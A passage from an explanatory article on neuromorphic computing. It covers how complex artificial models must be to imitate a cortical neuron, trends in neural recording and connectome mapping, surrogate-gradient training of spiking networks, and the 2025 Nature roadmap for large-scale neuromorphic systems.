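They ran the same test on a simple integrate-and-fire neuron and on a version of the rat cell without NMDA receptors. These receptors let current through a synapse more easily when the voltage around it is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on nearby inputs. The score in the table is the chance that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random millisecond without one.

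| Simulated cell | Network that imitated it well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron, 100 synapses | 1 unit | 0.997 |
| Rat neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Complete rat neuron | 7 layers of 128 units | 0.991 |

The version published in *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers for the complete cell. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own brain science centre in Jerusalem, translates this into 600 to 900 ordinary artificial neurons, which is consistent with five layers of 128 (640) to seven layers of 128 (896).

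A network can score near 1 and still make many mistakes, because spikes are rare. In the test with the simple neuron, the team set the network to raise a false alarm in 0.2% of milliseconds. That is about two false alarms a second, while the neuron fired only 2.1 times a second. Many of the false alarms were probably near misses, because predicted spikes clustered within about 10 milliseconds of real ones.

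The seven layers are also an upper limit. Beniaguev and colleagues warned that a much smaller network might do as well, and Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. Their ELM neuron is a single artificial neuron with several internal memories that fade at different rates. It needed between 10 and 20 memories to predict the rat cell accurately. The most compact version first adds together the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a branch of a dendrite does.

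The table compares models that reached about the same accuracy. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The last two columns show how long chipmakers would need to fit each model into the area that the smallest one takes up today, first if density doubled every two years, as it used to, and then if it doubled every 14 years, as SRAM density recently has.

| Model of the same cell | Parameters | Wait at 2 years per doubling | Wait at 14 years per doubling |
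|---|---|---|---|
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,000 | none | none |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 5 years | 38 years |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 10 years | 71 years |
| Network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million | 21 years | 144 years |

So a better description of the same cell saved as much memory as ten doublings of density. The waits are a worst case, because neurons of the same type could share most of their parameters. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that only the first layer of their network, which represents the synapses, would change as the cell learns. Sharing the other layers would save memory, but the chip would still have to do the arithmetic for every neuron.

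Even the smallest model is more complicated than the neurons on most chips. Its 8,000 parameters work out to about six for each of the rat cell's 1,278 inputs, while an ordinary artificial neuron has one per input. Human neurons may need more, since *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size imitated a human cell less accurately than a rat cell at every depth tested.

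The answer also depends on how closely the model has to match the cell. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that a two-layer network, with one layer for the dendrites and one for the cell body, could predict a similar cell's output. Studies of that period predicted average firing rates, which is easier than predicting each spike to the millisecond. In all this work the networks predicted the output of simulated neurons, so the results could not show anything about real neurons that the simulations left out.

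### How much of that a chip needs

A useful chip may not need to reproduce everything a cell does. Beniaguev and colleagues tested their cell with random input, so their network also had to learn responses that a living brain may never use. ELSC leaves open which of the cell's abilities the brain uses.

In their 2026 paper, Spieler and colleagues asked a question closer to a chip designer's. Given a fixed number of parameters, is it better to have many simple neurons or fewer complicated ones? They built networks of ELM neurons and divided the budget according to:

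P = N × (k_e + k_c)

P is the total number of parameters and N is the number of neurons. Each neuron has k_e parameters for its internal calculations and k_c for its connections. One task was to add two spoken digits, encoded as spikes, and the other was to predict the next character in Wikipedia text.

Networks performed better with more neurons and with more complex neurons, but with a fixed budget, the best networks used neurons of intermediate complexity. The researchers' explanation is that a very simple neuron passes on a poor version of its signal, while extra detail beyond a certain point hardly improves it. Adding neurons also brings diminishing returns, because they increasingly repeat each other's information. When the neurons sent only spikes, the optimum was sharper, so a poor choice of complexity reduced accuracy more.

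On the Wikipedia task, quadrupling the budget changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 internal memories each to 1,024 neurons with 25. The number of neurons only doubled, so counting neurons would have understated the growth in resources. This is a problem for forecasts based on neuron counts, even if the hardware improves exactly on schedule.

These networks were small, and parameter count is only a rough guide to silicon area. However, the team found a similar optimum when it limited computing operations or running time instead. The result suggests that today's very simple units may not be the best choice, but it does not show that a brain-like design would beat the largest conventional systems.

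The value of one feature can also depend on which others are present. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses the same type of network to study which inputs each neuron should receive. As the title indicates, the value of one wiring pattern depends on how complicated the neurons are. Designers who test features one at a time could therefore reject one that works only in combination with others. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible designs.

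### Recording more neurons

Neuroscience has exponential trends of its own. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at the same time had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes about 70 years.

Optical methods have since advanced faster. The BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme, set a goal of recording a million neurons at once in an awake animal, and in 2017 Aimone described that goal as coming within reach. In 2021 a team using a new kind of microscope recorded about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. But the microscope captured only about two images a second, too few to time individual spikes, which last about a thousandth of a second. Electrodes can time each spike but record far fewer neurons.

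Going from recording a million neurons to recording the human brain's 86 billion would take another 16.4 doublings, or about 115 years at the older pace. Faster methods could shorten that considerably. But a recording shows what neurons do in one situation, and researchers still have to work out which parts of the activity matter.

### Mapping the wiring

Wiring diagrams of the brain, or connectomes, record which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers cut a brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each cell from slice to slice. Researchers published the first nearly complete connectome in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024, the FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

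Between those two maps, the number of neurons doubled about every 4.3 years. If that continued, researchers would map a whole mouse brain, with some 70 million neurons, in the early 2060s, and a human brain around 2107. But two maps are very weak evidence of a trend, and progress was uneven, since most of the increase came after software could trace cells automatically. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with roughly 500 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times that volume.

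A map of the wiring may still not explain how the brain works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes Allen and Greaves, who argue by analogy that a complete anatomical diagram of a bird would not be enough to simulate its flight. Research on the worm supports their point, because its wiring has been known for 40 years and researchers still cannot reproduce all its behaviour from the diagram.

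Work on the fly, however, gives some evidence that simple model neurons are enough for some behaviours. In 2024 researchers simulated the fly's brain using the same leaky integrate-and-fire model for every neuron and taking the connections from the map. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted other neurons involved in starting to feed. Starting to feed is a fairly direct response, though, and the result provides little evidence about learning.

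In 2025 a team at Sandia ran the whole fly network on 12 Loihi 2 chips, far faster than a conventional simulation could. Each chip held an average of about 11,700 neurons, only 1.2% of the advertised million, because some fly neurons have far more connections than the hardware easily allows. At that density, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 7.4 million chips, compared with 86,000 at the advertised maximum.

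Synapses filled more of the space, with about 4.2 million per chip compared with a maximum of 120 million. At 8 bits per synapse, the maximum falls to about 15 million, so the fly's synapses would take up at most 28% of it. The team succeeded in running an irregular biological network on existing hardware, and better methods of fitting the network onto it could raise these percentages without a new chip.

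### Could neuroscience drive its own Moore's law?

Aimone proposes that knowledge of the brain could replace shrinking transistors as the source of exponential progress. Better chips have improved sensors and data analysis, which let neuroscientists collect more data. That data could lead to better algorithms and computers, which would help neuroscientists learn more.

He expects algorithms to gain new abilities by imitating different parts of the brain. Today's image recognition resembles an early stage of vision. Algorithms modeled on local feedback could handle time better, and those modeled on signals from higher to lower brain areas could use expectations to interpret visual input. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, might inspire systems that learn from a single example. Later algorithms might draw on the front of the brain, which neuroscientists understand less well.

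This proposal avoids the physical limits on transistors, and progress could continue after one algorithm stops improving, as long as researchers can draw the next from another part of the brain. But the step from data to ideas is a weak point in the loop. If each doubling of recorded neurons produced one useful new algorithm, and doubling took seven years, the number of algorithms would grow linearly while the data grew exponentially. For progress to be exponential, later algorithms would have to be much more valuable than earlier ones.

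Aimone's own examples suggest that neuroscience has been slow to influence computing. Much of deep learning rests on neuroscience from the 1940s and 1950s. Neuroscientists have studied the hippocampus about as much as the visual cortex, but it has had very little influence on computing. The transformer, the main advance in AI since then and the design behind today's language models, came from machine-learning research on translation.

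It is also unclear how to measure success. Aimone considers measuring how much training data an algorithm needs, since people often learn from far fewer examples than machines do. This is feasible, but he doubts the measure would suit every future algorithm. Moore already had a quantity to track and several years of data when he made his forecast. A better algorithm also may not need artificial neurons in hardware. If it runs well on a GPU, the growth Aimone hopes for would benefit conventional chips too.

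### Training networks that spike

After designers choose a neuron, they still need a way to train it. Developers usually train a neural network by calculating how a tiny change in each synapse would affect the error, then adjusting all the synapses to reduce it. This is difficult with a spiking neuron because a tiny change in its voltage usually doesn't affect whether it fires, so the calculated slope is zero. At the firing threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1, so the slope is undefined.

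The usual solution is to keep the real spikes when running the network but pretend during training that the jump is a smooth curve. SuperSpike, the method that Spieler and colleagues used for their spiking networks, replaces the slope with:

slope = 1 / (1 + β × |V − θ|)²

V is the neuron's voltage, θ is its threshold and β sets how quickly the slope falls away from the threshold. With β = 10, a neuron exactly at the threshold has a slope of 1, one 0.1 below it has a slope of 0.25, and one 0.9 below it has a slope of 0.01. Neurons that nearly fired therefore learn the most. The method works well in practice, but the slopes are not the true ones, and errors can build up over many layers or time steps.

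Training over many time steps also takes a lot of memory. The standard method works backward through every step to find which earlier spikes caused an error, so the computer has to store each neuron's state at every step. One example in the spoken-digit task lasts 1,000 steps, so a network of 1,024 neurons with 25 internal memories each would have to store about 25.6 million values for it. Researchers therefore usually train these networks on GPUs, even if the networks will later run on neuromorphic chips.

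Developers can avoid this by training an ordinary network and converting it to a spiking one. The simplest conversion represents each number by how many spikes a neuron sends. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so it can take up to 255 time steps to express, and every spike uses energy. Codes based on spike timing need fewer spikes but are harder to train.

The software is less mature too. A program written for one GPU usually runs on the next with few changes. Neuromorphic chips differ in their neuron models, precision and limits on connections, so developers often have to adapt a network to each chip, as the Sandia team did with the fly. Aimone noted in 2017 that engineers were building general-purpose neuromorphic systems before anyone had the algorithms to use them, and that the systems had met a mixed reception because they lacked clear applications. Because few customers own these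 chips, developers have little reason to write algorithms for them.

### The 2025 roadmap

*Neuromorphic computing at scale*, published in *Nature* in January 2025, is the field's most prominent attempt at a shared plan. In it, Dhireesha Kudithipudi, Catherine Schuman and 21 colleagues, including Aimone and Vineyard from Sandia, describe the features large neuromorphic systems should have. Sparsity is one of the most important. The brain grows many connections early in life and later removes many of them, and a chip that did the same could save space and energy.

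The plan also covers programming tools, applications and cooperation between universities and companies. These are sensible priorities, since better chips alone would not solve the training and software problems. The researchers do not expect one design to suit every use. A sensor running on a small battery and a machine for simulating brains need different neurons and levels of precision.

Unlike the old chip roadmaps, *Neuromorphic computing at scale* sets no numerical target for the device itself, so a company that makes a smaller or more efficient artificial neuron still has to show that its design is the right one to build.
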